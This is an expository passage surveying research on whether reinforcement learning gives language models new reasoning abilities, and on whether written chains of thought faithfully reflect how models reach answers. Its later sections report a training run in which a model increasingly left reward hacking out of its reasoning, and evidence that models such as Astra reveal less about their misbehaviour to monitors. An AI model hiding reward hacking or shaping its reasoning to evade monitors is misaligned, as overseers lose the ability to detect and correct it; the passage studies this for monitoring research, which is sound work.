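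Large gains from very little training, like those Liu and colleagues got from programming exercises, also suggest that the model already had the ability. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) formally defines the difference between bringing out a latent ability and teaching a new one.

### Counting many attempts

To find out whether a model succeeds now and then, researchers use pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then

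pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that solves a problem on 2% of attempts nearly always fails on a single try, but its chance of at least one success in 100 tries is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%. For a model that can't solve the problem, that chance stays at zero. But 100 failures in a row don't prove that a model can't solve it, because they are compatible with a success rate of up to about 3%.

Pass@k can rank two models differently depending on k. Suppose a base model solves problem A on 30% of attempts and problem B on 2%. Reinforcement learning then raises A to 90% and lowers B to zero. (These numbers are invented.) The averages over the two problems are:

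| | pass@1 | pass@100 |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 16% | 93% |
| After training | 45% | 50% |

The trained model is much more useful to someone who reads only one answer, but it can no longer solve B.

### Do base models catch up?

The dispute is about reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program scores each attempt by checking its final answer. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models on mathematics, programming and problems with images before and after this training.

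The trained models solved more problems with one attempt at each, but the base models caught up and usually overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion weights outscored its trained version by about 9 percentage points when both had 128 attempts per problem. In one training run, the share of training problems solved in a single attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved within 256 attempts fell.

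Yue and colleagues also examined whether the base model could have written the trained model's solutions. They took two problems from the AIME, a difficult American school competition, and calculated the probability the base model gave to the trained model's solutions. These solutions were about as probable as the ones the base model itself tends to write. The researchers conclude that reinforcement learning makes a model find its existing solution paths more often but adds no new ones. Two problems are weak evidence for such a general claim. Stronger evidence is that the base model could also solve nearly all the AIME problems the trained model solved.

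Distillation gave a different result. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's written solutions scored clearly higher than its base model even at large k. Yue and colleagues infer that imitating a stronger teacher can extend what a model is able to solve.

*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern in a newer model, Qwen3-4B, tested on 120 AIME problems. Reinforcement learning raised pass@1 from 10.3% to 19.8%, but at 256 attempts the untrained model caught up, scoring 61.6% to the trained model's 61.4%.

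### Lucky guesses and short training

Pass@k counts a correct answer however the model reached it. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a blind guess has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right. Blind guessing would solve about 23% of problems with 256 tries each, and about 64% with 1,024. Models don't guess blindly, but one that has narrowed the answer down to a few dozen numbers is likely to guess it in far fewer tries.

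To check whether the base model was reaching correct answers by guessing, Yue and colleagues read its solutions by hand. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, the base model solved 25 problems in fewer than 5% of its attempts. For 24 of them, at least one attempt contained correct reasoning. The same was true of five of the six such AIME problems they could judge. The base models also caught up on programming problems, where a program rarely passes a set of tests by luck, so guessing can't explain the whole pattern.

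Correct answers reached through flawed reasoning may explain part of base models' pass@k scores. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) introduces a stricter measure, CoT-Pass@K, which counts an attempt only if both the answer and the reasoning are right. Another language model checks the reasoning. The paper reports that a 32-billion-parameter base model often reached correct answers through flawed reasoning, so ordinary pass@k overstates how well base models reason.

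Another objection is that the training runs were too short or too narrow. The 2025 paper *ProRL* argues that prolonged reinforcement learning can enable a model to solve problems that its base model fails even when sampled many times. Yue and colleagues had left open whether a model trained for longer would overtake its base model.

### When reinforcement learning adds something

The usual training method, GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), compares several attempts at the same problem. Each attempt gets a reward r of 1 or 0, and its influence on the weights depends on its advantage:

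advantage = (r − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

If one of eight attempts is right, the mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33. The right attempt has an advantage of about +2.6 and each wrong one about −0.4. If all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) presents this as one reason ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't take a model beyond what its base model could already do. When a model solves a problem in 2% of attempts, only about 15% of groups of eight attempts contain a correct one, and when it succeeds once in 10,000 attempts, fewer than 0.1% of groups do.

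They propose giving the model a little help with problems at the limit of its ability. They sampled 256 attempts per problem to find that limit, fine-tuned the model on a teacher's solutions to 20 problems close to it, and then applied reinforcement learning. They repeated this cycle for a total of three rounds. Across five models, the method raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 points over the base models, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. Because the teacher supplied some of the solution methods, this doesn't show that reinforcement learning alone can expand the range of problems a model can solve, but it does show that very little teaching may be enough for it to start doing so.

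*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) offers an explanation for the conflicting results. In its controlled experiments, reinforcement learning raised pass@128 above the base model only if the original training had barely covered the task and the practice problems were neither too easy nor too hard. Studies that found no gain mostly used mathematics and programming, which the original training covers heavily, while those that found gains often used artificial tasks.

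One of these artificial tasks shows in detail what a model can gain from training. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) trained a small model from scratch on rules for rewriting strings of letters, so they knew everything it had seen. One rule turns "ae" into "c" and another turns "bc" into "a". The model learned to apply one rule at a time, turning "bae" into "bc" and then into "a". The researchers then gave it long strings to reduce to a single letter, with an output limit too short to write out every step this way.

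After reinforcement learning that rewarded only well-formed output and the right final letter, the model went from "bae" to "a" in one step, though its original training had contained no such shortcuts. Before reinforcement learning, it had solved 17.5% of 80 new problems and none of the 32 hardest, with 1,024 attempts at each. Afterward, it reliably solved even the hardest ones within 16 attempts. Qwen3-4B showed a similar gain when Abdulsalam and colleagues trained it to simplify logic circuits.

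Whether this counts as a new ability depends on the definition. The model had already learned both rules, and with a higher output limit it might have solved the problems the slow way.

The researchers also fine-tuned a copy of the model on its own successful attempts, much as STaR does. This copy picked up many invalid shortcuts, because fine-tuning reinforces everything in a successful attempt, including mistakes that didn't prevent success. GRPO also uses failed attempts, where invalid shortcuts are more common, so it makes the shortcuts less probable. A similar problem could arise with causal explanations if researchers fine-tuned a model on every explanation that a judge accepted as a whole, including those with false steps.

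Models seem to learn new combinations of skills much more easily than new skills. In the programming tasks of *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), a trained model passed 60% to 70% of the tasks that combined familiar skills in unfamiliar ways, but stayed near zero on tasks with qualitatively new behaviour. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports that practice on basic skills helped little with tasks that also required an unpractised skill, and that training directly on those tasks helped far more.

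Greater reliability can also look like a new ability. Suppose a solution takes ten steps and a model gets each one right 60% of the time. It completes the solution in only 0.6% of attempts. If training raises the success rate per step to 95%, the model completes the solution in 60% of attempts. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning does create new abilities, by making the model better at sub-tasks it can already solve until it can combine them into longer solutions. Others could describe the same change as the model getting better at what it could already do, so the dispute is partly about what counts as a new ability.

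In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) argues that the question has no single answer and proposes measuring, before training, how often complete solutions appear in a large sample and whether the model can carry out each part separately.

- If complete solutions already turn up, reinforcement learning can make them more frequent.
- If the model can do the parts but almost never the whole, it has to learn to combine them.
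- If it can't do the parts, it needs to be taught those first.

In Qu's experiments with three small models, mastering every part of a task was not always enough for reinforcement learning to teach the combination. Some models failed to improve because they never produced a complete solution during training. A modest number of worked examples of the combination made reinforcement learning effective. The best answer so far is probably that reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine skills it already has if the model sometimes produces a complete solution. This explains both the gains and the failures. It is also testable, although Qu acknowledges that a solution that never appears in a sample may still have a small probability.

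### Steering a base model

Other researchers try to make a base model perform like its trained version without changing its weights. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) did this in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* by changing activations, the numbers a model computes internally while it processes text.

1. They sorted sentences from a trained model's reasoning into 5 to 15 kinds according to the activations. Kinds of reasoning include checking a result and setting a smaller goal.
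2. For each kind, they searched for a direction in the base model's activations that makes the base model reason in that way.
3. The base model then wrote solutions while the trained model processed the same text. Wherever the two would have chosen different next tokens, software used the trained model's activations to pick a kind of reasoning and steered the base model towards it.

The table shows the percentage of problems solved by two pairs of 32-billion-parameter models. Open-Reasoner-Zero was trained with reinforcement learning, and R1-Distill was trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1.

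| Trained model | Test | Base | Steered base | Trained | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | GSM8K | 69.5 | 95.5 | 97.2 | 94% |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | MATH500 | 61.1 | 81.8 | 95.8 | 60% |
| R1-Distill | GSM8K | 69.4 | 78.4 | 97.6 | 32% |
| R1-Distill | MATH500 | 61.0 | 66.4 | 97.5 | 15% |

Across three tests, steering closed about 76% of the gap for the four models trained by reinforcement learning. Venhoff and colleagues report 11% for distilled models, but the results in their table average to 11% only if they include QwQ-32B, which was trained by both methods. The four purely distilled models average about 8%.

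For the models trained by reinforcement learning, the software steered only about 5% to 12% of tokens. The choice of direction mattered. In two of these pairs of base and trained models, steering towards a random kind of reasoning closed only 20% to 28% of the gap between the two models, and random directions made the base model worse.

Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use kinds of reasoning it already has, whereas distillation adds new ones. This agrees with the contrast Yue and colleagues found. However, the steered model had a great deal of help from the trained model, which determined when to intervene and what kind of reasoning to use. The researchers had also fitted the directions to the trained model's choice of words. For the two larger models trained by reinforcement learning, about half of the gap on the harder mathematics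 tests remained. The researchers acknowledge that the low figures for distilled models could also mean that the method failed to find good directions.

### Sampling from a base model

Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, got better answers from base models without help from a model that had received further training. Their method, power sampling, draws each complete text with probability proportional to p^α, where p is the text's probability under the base model. They used α = 4. This favours the more probable complete texts, whereas a low temperature favours the more probable tokens one at a time.

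The two methods can disagree. Suppose a model can explain lost working days in only four ways, with these invented probabilities:

| Complete text | p | p² |
|---|---|---|
| "Smoke…" | 0.40 | 0.16 |
| "Money…", version 1 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| "Money…", version 2 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| "Money…", version 3 | 0.20 | 0.04 |

"Money" is the more probable first word, at 0.60 against 0.40 for "Smoke". A temperature of 0.5 squares these probabilities and rescales them, which raises "Money" to 69%. Power sampling with α = 2 squares the probabilities of the complete texts instead, which gives "Smoke" 0.16 out of 0.28, or 57%. Power sampling therefore favours an opening that leads to one very probable text over one that leads to many less probable texts. This can help in reasoning, where a probable first step may not lead to any very probable solution.

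Nobody can list every possible text, so the software approximates the result. It writes a draft, picks a random position, rewrites everything after it, and compares the probabilities of the two versions. It usually keeps the more probable one, then repeats the process. In the experiments, this took about nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. *Power-SMC* (2026) describes a version that is 7 to 40 times faster with comparable accuracy.

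The table gives the percentage of correct answers for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The reinforcement learning used mathematics problems only.

| | Mathematics (MATH500) | Programming (HumanEval) | Science (GPQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 49.6 | 32.9 | 27.8 |
| Low temperature | 69.0 | 51.2 | 35.3 |
| Power sampling | 74.8 | 57.3 | 38.9 |
| Reinforcement learning | 78.5 | 53.7 | 39.9 |

On mathematics, power sampling recovers 87% of the gain from reinforcement learning. But sampling at a low temperature recovers 67% on its own, so much of the apparent gain only makes up for overly random sampling. Random sampling had also hurt GPT-3's explanations on WikiWhy. The largest advantage Karan and Du report over reinforcement learning is almost 60 points, on programming with Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini. That result is weak evidence about base models, because training had lowered the model's score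 from 21.3% to 13.4%.

Zhang and colleagues retested power sampling with newer models and harder problems. It recovered only 18% to 27% of the gain from reinforcement learning on MATH-500 and brought no consistent gain on the AIME. Qwen3-4B solved 9.6% of the 2024 AIME problems with power sampling, 16.7% with greedy decoding and 23.1% after reinforcement learning. Power sampling fell short partly because it left 22.4% of solutions without a final answer, compared with 12.2% for ordinary sampling.

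They then had the base model write the solutions but used the trained model's first choice of token wherever it differed from the base model's. This replaced only about 4% of tokens but raised accuracy from 10.0% to 18.4%, which is 90.5% of the gain from reinforcement learning. Just making the base model start with "Alright", as the trained model does, recovered 35% of the gain. Inserting "Wait" according to a fixed rule, to imitate how the trained model pauses to check its work, lowered accuracy to 4.5%.

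Reinforcement learning evidently changes few tokens, but those tokens may contain the hardest decisions. A chess player who gets a grandmaster's advice on one move in 25 may win far more games, but that wouldn't show the player could have found those moves alone. The same caution applies to the steering experiment by Venhoff and colleagues.

### A test on causal questions

*Generalization of RLVR Using Causal Reasoning as a Testbed* (Lu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) studies causal questions whose answers a program can check. Each question describes ten yes-or-no variables, including which influence which and with what probabilities, and asks for the probability of one of them. The questions are of three types, which the earlier coal example can illustrate.

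- **Association:** Many people in a town miss work. How likely is it that the town burns a lot of coal? With the earlier numbers, the probability rises from 50% to 70%, because absence is evidence of coal.
- **Intervention:** The authorities close all workplaces for a day. How likely is it now that the town burns a lot of coal? The probability stays at 50%, because forcing people to stay at home says nothing about coal.
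- **Counterfactual:** In a coal town where many people missed work, how likely is it that many would have missed work if the town had burned no coal?

The researchers trained versions of Qwen2.5 with 3, 7 and 32 billion weights on one of three question types at a time, then tested them on all three types. With reinforcement learning, the model wrote out its reasoning and got most of its reward for a correct answer. With supervised fine-tuning, it learned to give the right probabilities immediately.

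When the test questions were of the same type as the training questions, reinforcement learning did better than fine-tuning on association and intervention for the two larger models, but worse for the smallest model and on counterfactual questions. When the types differed, reinforcement learning did better for both larger models. It also did better on the more complex questions, while fine-tuning tended to do better on simple ones.

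Only one group of models wrote out its reasoning, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training method. On association and intervention questions, the largest model did better when instructed to reason, without further training, than when fine-tuned to answer directly. Much of the advantage of reinforcement learning therefore came from an ability the model already had.

Training did improve that ability. The larger models made fewer mistakes such as treating an intervention as an observation, and more often dealt with intermediate variables one or two at a time instead of writing out one huge sum. These findings depend on another language model, o4-mini, which classified 80 solutions per question type. One of the researchers checked some of its classifications and agreed with 25 of 30 on errors and 37 of 40 on method.

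Training had the opposite effect on the smallest model. It tried to calculate before training and almost always failed, but afterwards it often just stated a number. It had so few successful calculations to learn from that guessing probably brought more reward. On counterfactual questions, no model tried the standard method of modelling the real and the imagined world side by side. Hints about this method in the prompt barely changed accuracy, so failing to think of it was not the models' only problem. These results fit Qu's account, in which reinforcement learning needs some success to start from.

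Each question gave every causal link and its strength, so the models had to calculate with a known mechanism, whereas in WikiWhy they have to supply the mechanism themselves.

### Explanations without an answer key

Almost all of these results come from tasks with answers that a program can check, which causal explanations don't have. *Escaping the Verifier* (2025) describes the need for checkable answers as a basic limit of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards and proposes learning from demonstrations instead.

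Even when a question has a final answer, rewarding a model for getting it right doesn't guarantee good reasoning steps. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) includes a test of whether a second model can work out the answer from the reasoning alone. The paper concludes that rewarding correct answers is not enough to make reasoning pass this test. This matters more for causal explanation than for mathematics, where a user may care only about the answer.

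Pass@k is also much harder to apply to explanations. The judge that Chan and colleagues used accepted 2% to 6% of explanations designed to explain nothing. If a judge accepts 2% of empty explanations at random, a model that never explains anything will still appear to succeed at least once in 100 attempts for 87% of cause-effect pairs. At 6%, the figure is nearly 100%. People would have to check the accepted explanations before anyone could conclude that a model had the ability all along.

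The method is workable with fewer attempts and human raters. Wiegreffe and colleagues used a similar method when they had raters judge five explanations per question, and GPT-3 could clearly explain more than its greedy answers showed.

Qu's two measurements could also be adapted to WikiWhy. Researchers would ask a model about each link in an explanation separately, such as whether coal smoke makes people ill, and have people rate a handful of the model's complete explanations. If the model answers the link questions correctly but never combines the links, it would need practice in combining them. If it gets the link questions wrong, it would need to be taught the facts. Neither measurement exists for the GPT-2 and GPT-3 models in the original experiment, so their scores can't show whether GPT-2 lacked the facts or the ability to combine them. Most WikiWhy explanations are a single sentence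 and leave little to combine, so the test would be most informative on longer chains like the one about coal.

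## Does the explanation a model writes show how it reached its judgement?

A model's explanation can be right about how coal smoke keeps people in Turkey from work but wrong about why the model answered that coal causes lost working days. For example, if a model was trained on many newspaper articles that repeated HEAL's estimate, it may answer from memory when someone asks whether coal power causes lost working days. The steps about smoke and illness in its explanation would then be correct but play no part in the answer.

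An explanation is faithful to the degree that it reflects what produced the model's answer. Faithfulness is hardly an issue on WikiWhy, because the question already states that the cause led to the effect and the model has no judgement of its own to explain. It becomes an issue when a model has to judge whether one thing causes another and give its reasons, which is what people usually want in practice.

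A model writes one token at a time, so reasons it writes after an answer can't have influenced that answer, though both may draw on the same knowledge. Reasons written before the answer could have influenced it, and most tests of faithfulness check whether they did.

### Changing the steps

The most direct test is to change the steps and see whether the answer changes. Suppose a model writes that burning coal pollutes the air, that polluted air makes people ill and that ill people stay at home, and then concludes that coal power causes Turkey to lose working days. Researchers can have the model answer again with the last two steps deleted, or with the second step replaced by a false one, such as "Filters catch all the smoke before anyone breathes it." If the model gives the same answer each time, the answer probably didn't depend on the steps.

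Paul, West and colleagues (2024), in *Making Reasoning Matter*, turned this idea into a measurement. They borrowed it from mediation analysis, a statistical method for separating the effect that one thing has on another directly from the effect that passes through something in between. Here the thing in between is the written reasoning. Call the original question X₀ and its steps R₀. The researchers also need a slightly altered question X₁, with its own steps R₁. For an answer Y to the original question,

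direct effect = P(Y | X₀, R₀) − P(Y | X₁, R₀)

indirect effect = P(Y | X₀, R₀) − P(Y | X₀, R₁)

The direct effect is how much the answer changes when only the question changes, and the indirect effect is how much it changes when only the steps change. In the coal example, X₁ could be the question of whether hydropower makes Turkey lose working days, and R₁ could be the reasoning that water-driven turbines give off no smoke, so nobody falls ill. The table gives invented probabilities that each of two models answers "yes".

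| Question | Steps | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coal | Coal | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Coal | Hydropower | 0.85 | 0.20 |
| Hydropower | Coal | 0.30 | 0.90 |

Model A has an indirect effect of 0.10 and a direct effect of 0.65, so its answer depends mainly on the question. Model B has an indirect effect of 0.75 and a direct effect of 0.05, so its answer depends mainly on the steps. Both may have written the same three sentences about smoke, so a reader who saw only those sentences couldn't tell which model's answer depends mainly on them.

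The test measures reliance, which is slightly different from faithfulness. Someone who can do a sum in their head may still write out the working for a teacher, and that working can be an accurate record even though they would have got the same result without it. Likewise, a model that already knows what coal smoke does may answer correctly even after someone corrupts its second step. A model may also lean towards "yes" for some other reason and write steps that fit. Changing those steps could still change the answer, so the indirect effect would be high even though the steps don't show where the judgement came from.

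The test also requires an actual intervention. In *Unveiling and Causalizing CoT*, Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025) define the causal effect of one reasoning step on the next with the same "do" notation that Haghighat and Janzing use for pathways. But they measure the effect by prompting a language model to rate the impact of each step out of 100. These ratings are a model's estimates, and a step can be rated highly without having influenced the answer.

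### Twelve models, and one trained to use its steps

Paul and colleagues tested twelve models, all long since replaced by newer ones. GPT-4 generated the altered questions, and the researchers removed the bad ones by hand. In a question about whether Poseidon is similar to the god Vulcan, for example, GPT-4 replaced Vulcan with Neptune. The table shows the results for the two models the researchers tested with steps of their own. Accuracy is the percentage of right answers with the original steps, and the effects are drops in accuracy, in percentage points.

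| Task | Model | Accuracy | Indirect effect | Direct effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (StrategyQA) | ChatGPT | 69.2 | 15.3 | 9.1 |
| | GPT-4 | 93.5 | 40.0 | 22.2 |
| School arithmetic (GSM8K) | ChatGPT | 70.1 | 56.3 | 1.0 |
| | GPT-4 | 81.1 | 21.0 | 30.0 |
| Questions about causes | ChatGPT | 58.8 | 21.1 | 27.4 |
| | GPT-4 | 72.5 | 29.1 | 48.0 |

On the questions about causes, changing the question affected both models more than changing the steps did. Paul and colleagues report that GPT-4 changed its answer only 30% of the time when its steps were altered, which matches the average of its three indirect effects. Those effects are net losses in accuracy, and some answers could have gone from wrong to right, so the share that changed may have been higher.

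GPT-4 had a low indirect effect in arithmetic because, when it was given steps for the altered problem, it often treated them as mistaken and continued with correct ones. By this measure, a model that spots errors in its reasoning looks less faithful than one that follows them. The same objection applies to the corrupted coal step, because a well-informed model has good reason to doubt that filters catch all the smoke.

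The researchers gave eleven of the models reasoning written by GPT-4. This shows whether a model uses the steps it is given, but not whether the steps it writes itself reflect its thinking. In arithmetic, Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters had an indirect effect of 27.5 points, compared with 1.4 for the chatbot version, which was trained on human feedback. Paul and colleagues suspect that this training discourages faithful reasoning. However, ChatGPT, which had the same kind of training, had an indirect effect of 57.8 in arithmetic, more than three times its direct effect. On the questions about causes, most of these models did little better than guessing, so neither effect could be large.

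The researchers then tried to train a model to rely on its steps. Their method, FRODO, uses two small models. The first writes the steps. It learns from pairs of texts to prefer correct steps to irrelevant ones and to counterfactual ones, which would lead to a different answer. The second model reads the question and the steps and gives the answer. Its loss has three parts:

- −log P(right answer | question, correct steps)
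- −log P(wrong answer | question, counterfactual steps)
- a penalty that disappears once correct steps favour the right answer over counterfactual steps by a set margin

The second part is unusual because it would train the model to answer "no" to the coal question after reading steps about perfect filters. The model then can't answer correctly just by remembering that coal is linked to lost working days, because the right output depends on which steps it has just read.

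On general-knowledge questions, a model with 3 billion weights had an indirect effect of 39.9 points when trained with FRODO, compared with 32.2 after ordinary fine-tuning on written reasoning. The gain was smaller on a second set of questions, from 29.2 to 31.2. FRODO also improved the accuracy of a model with 770 million weights by an average of 5 points over four tasks, according to the paper's table (its text gives 4.1).

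The higher indirect effect is partly expected, since the training rewards the same behaviour that the test measures. However, a model that depends on its steps will give a wrong answer whenever the steps are wrong, whereas GPT-4 could recover. The gain in accuracy suggests that this dependence was still worthwhile for small models in 2024, because they had little knowledge to rely on instead.

Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe a more recent, related method. They reward reasoning for being informative about the model's own output, in the information-theoretic sense that someone who has read the reasoning should be better able to predict what the model writes next. The method needs no labelled answers. They tried it on three models whose written reasoning had become less revealing, for example because earlier training had shortened it, and the reasoning became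 more revealing in all three. The method also helped with models whose reasoning had not been degraded. However, text that only announces the answer in advance would also be informative in this sense, so a high score doesn't guarantee that the reasoning includes the mechanism.

### Planting a hint

Tampering with the steps can't detect an influence that the steps never mention. To find one, researchers add something to the prompt that shouldn't affect the answer but probably will, then check whether the written reasoning mentions it. Paul and colleagues recount that Turpin and colleagues did this in 2023 by building a bias into the examples in the prompt or editing the question, and found that chains of thought are not always faithful.

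In an invented example, researchers ask a model 100 questions about causes, first plainly and then with the remark that a famous economist thinks the answer is no. The answer changes to "no" on 40 questions, and the reasoning mentions the economist in 10 of those cases. If the answers are sampled at random, some would have changed without the remark. If repeating the plain question turns 8 answers into "no", only about 32 of the 40 changes are due to the economist. The share of these in which the reasoning mentions the economist could then be as high as 10 in 32, or 31%, rather than 10 in 40, or 25%. In the remaining cases, the model may have written a sensible argument about filters or sick pay without mentioning the economist.

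*Monitoring Monitorability*, a paper from OpenAI, generalises this. Some of its tests make a controlled change to the input and check whether a monitor, usually another language model, can detect the effect in the written reasoning. Others check whether a monitor can tell which route a model took to a solution, or predict a property of the output, such as whether a program cheats on its tests. These tests are more practical than checking whether an explanation is faithful in every detail, because the explanation only has to be faithful enough for a monitor to catch what matters.

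Training can lead a model to leave reward hacking, which means getting a high score by exploiting a weakness in the scoring rule, out of its written reasoning. Google examined a small training run, not part of any released model, in which the scoring put pressure on the written reasoning as well as the result. The safety card for Gemini 4 Argon, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), reports that the share of hacks the reasoning did not mention rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end. Signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26% in relative terms, while words associated with hacking fell by 61%. In a comparable run where the scoring had no access to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its hacks about as often as before.

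This result matters for training models to give causal explanations. If a judge rewards a model for steps that look sound, the model learns to write them. That suits someone who wants a good account of coal smoke, but it's a poor way to find out what the model's judgement is based on. A developer who wants both may need two separate texts, a private chain of thought that no judge scores and a polished explanation for the reader.

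### Is written reasoning becoming less revealing?

In 2025, researchers from most of the leading AI companies and several independent groups argued that written reasoning gives people a useful view of what a model is doing. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) called it a new and fragile opportunity in the subtitle of *Chain of Thought Monitorability*. In *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, OpenAI wrote that monitoring a model's reasoning could be far more effective than monitoring only its actions and outputs, but warned that changes in training or continued scaling might spoil it.

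By late 2026, much of the evidence pointed that way. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) tracks two abilities that should make a model's written reasoning less informative: solving problems without writing any reasoning, and shaping its written reasoning on request, called controllability.

Models get better at reasoning without written steps as the base model gets better at predicting text. Researchers usually measure how well a model predicts text by its perplexity, which is exp(L/n) for a text of n tokens, where L is the sum of the tokens' negative log probabilities. A model that gives every actual token a probability of 0.5 has a perplexity of 2, and lower is better. OpenAI found that lower perplexity and some changes in architecture improve reasoning without a chain of thought. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought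 monitorability* (Draganover, 2026) collects further evidence for the link with perplexity. If the link holds, written steps will become less revealing as a side effect of ordinary progress, even if no one trains models to hide their reasoning. Indirect effects like those that Paul and colleagues measured should also shrink, because a model that can work out the answer without the steps needs them less.

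Findings on controllability have changed within a year. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* describes a test in which 13 models solved problems while following an instruction about their reasoning, such as using only lowercase letters or avoiding certain words. They complied in 0.1% to 15.4% of cases. These low scores were reassuring because a model that can't keep a word out of its reasoning probably can't keep a motive out of it either. In one small open model, reinforcement learning on mathematics cut controllability by more than a factor of ten. However, the November study found that reinforcement learning and training on text written by models can increase it. The results are compatible, since the kind of reinforcement learning may matter, but the earlier one is no longer much reason for optimism. Cheng also notes that Google's Gemini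 3.1 Pro controls its reasoning unusually well, which nobody noticed when it was released because the test didn't exist yet.

OpenAI acknowledges that both quantities are indirect measures. More direct evidence comes from its Astra model. The system card, quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, reports that Astra's chain of thought contains less incriminating information about its misbehaviour than earlier models' chains of thought did. *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) describes safety researchers' view that Astra reasons less in visible text. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) work at the UK AI Security Institute, which tests models before their release. They found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

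### Steps that the model doesn't write

If models can reason without writing, the intermediate steps may exist in their activations. These steps are hard to find because activations are numbers without labels, but in 2025 researchers at Anthropic found them for a two-step question.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the unfinished sentence "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and the model immediately answered "Austin". To find out how, they built an approximate copy of the model from 30 million features, which are components that often become active for one recognisable concept, such as Texas. They then traced which features influenced which others on the way to the answer.

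The trace contained two routes. In one, "Dallas" activated features for Texas, which combined with features for state capitals to produce "Austin". The other led more or less directly from "Dallas" to "Austin". The model evidently used both at once, which complicates the usual question of whether a model reasons or remembers.

The trace describes the copy, so the researchers checked it by intervening in the original model. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, the model completed the sentence with something that wasn't a capital, while the Texas features were largely unchanged. In the most telling intervention, they replaced the middle step by activating California features, taken from a similar sentence about Oakland, in place of the Texas features. The model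 then answered "Sacramento", even though the prompt still mentioned Dallas.

This applies the logic of Paul and colleagues' indirect effect to an internal step instead of a written one. If the Texas features had become active alongside the answer without helping to cause it, replacing them would not have changed the answer.

Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that they chose the published cases from among the successes. Even in these cases, the trace covers only a small part of what the model computes. The study shows that unwritten steps can exist and can matter, but it doesn't establish how often they do.

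Behavioural tests can cover more cases but reveal less about each. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, Greenblatt built a set of questions that require a model to combine facts without writing out any intermediate steps. One example is "Which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Tesla died?" The answer is radon, because he died at 86. The facts are unrelated, so their combination is unlikely to appear in any training text, and always guessing the most common answer would be right less than 5% of the time.

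| Model | Two facts | Three facts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

These models date from 2025 or earlier, and all of them were at or near chance when they had to combine four facts. Even so, the results suggest that models combine facts from their original training much more easily than the invented facts Balesni and colleagues used, which models could hardly ever combine without writing out the middle step. The Gemini 3 Pro result is less certain because nobody can switch off that model's reasoning. Greenblatt used a workaround and counted any answer with visible reasoning as wrong, but can't quite rule out that some reasoning went unreported.

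Gemini's accuracy on four-fact questions is lower than the roughly 19% it would reach if the fourth fact reduced accuracy by the same proportion as the third (0.34 × 0.34 / 0.60). Perhaps a model runs out of layers in which to look up one fact after another. Claude Opus 4.5 correctly answered more than 75% of four-step questions when the prompt contained tables of all the relevant facts and repeated the question, so recalling facts probably uses more of those layers than combining them does.

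Adding meaningless text, the numbers from 1 to 300, after the question also raised Gemini's score, from 46% to 60% on questions involving two facts and from 18% to 34% on those involving three. The numbers contain no reasoning, but each extra token gives the model another round of internal computation. So when a model does better after writing three sentences about smoke, the content of those sentences may not be the only reason.

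### What hidden steps would say about understanding

A correct written explanation is weak evidence of understanding, since the model may have recited the steps from memory. Evidence that the model also goes through these steps internally could help, because it would show that the model uses them to reach its judgements as well as to write its explanations.

In a causal version of the Dallas experiment, researchers might ask a model whether a district with coal power will have more sick leave, without letting it write out its reasoning. They would look for features related to dirty air that become active between "coal" and the answer, then replace them with features for clean air taken from a prompt about hydropower. If the model now predicts ordinary sick leave although the prompt still mentions coal, its judgement depended on the unwritten step about air. If it still predicts more, it probably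 linked coal to sick leave without that step.

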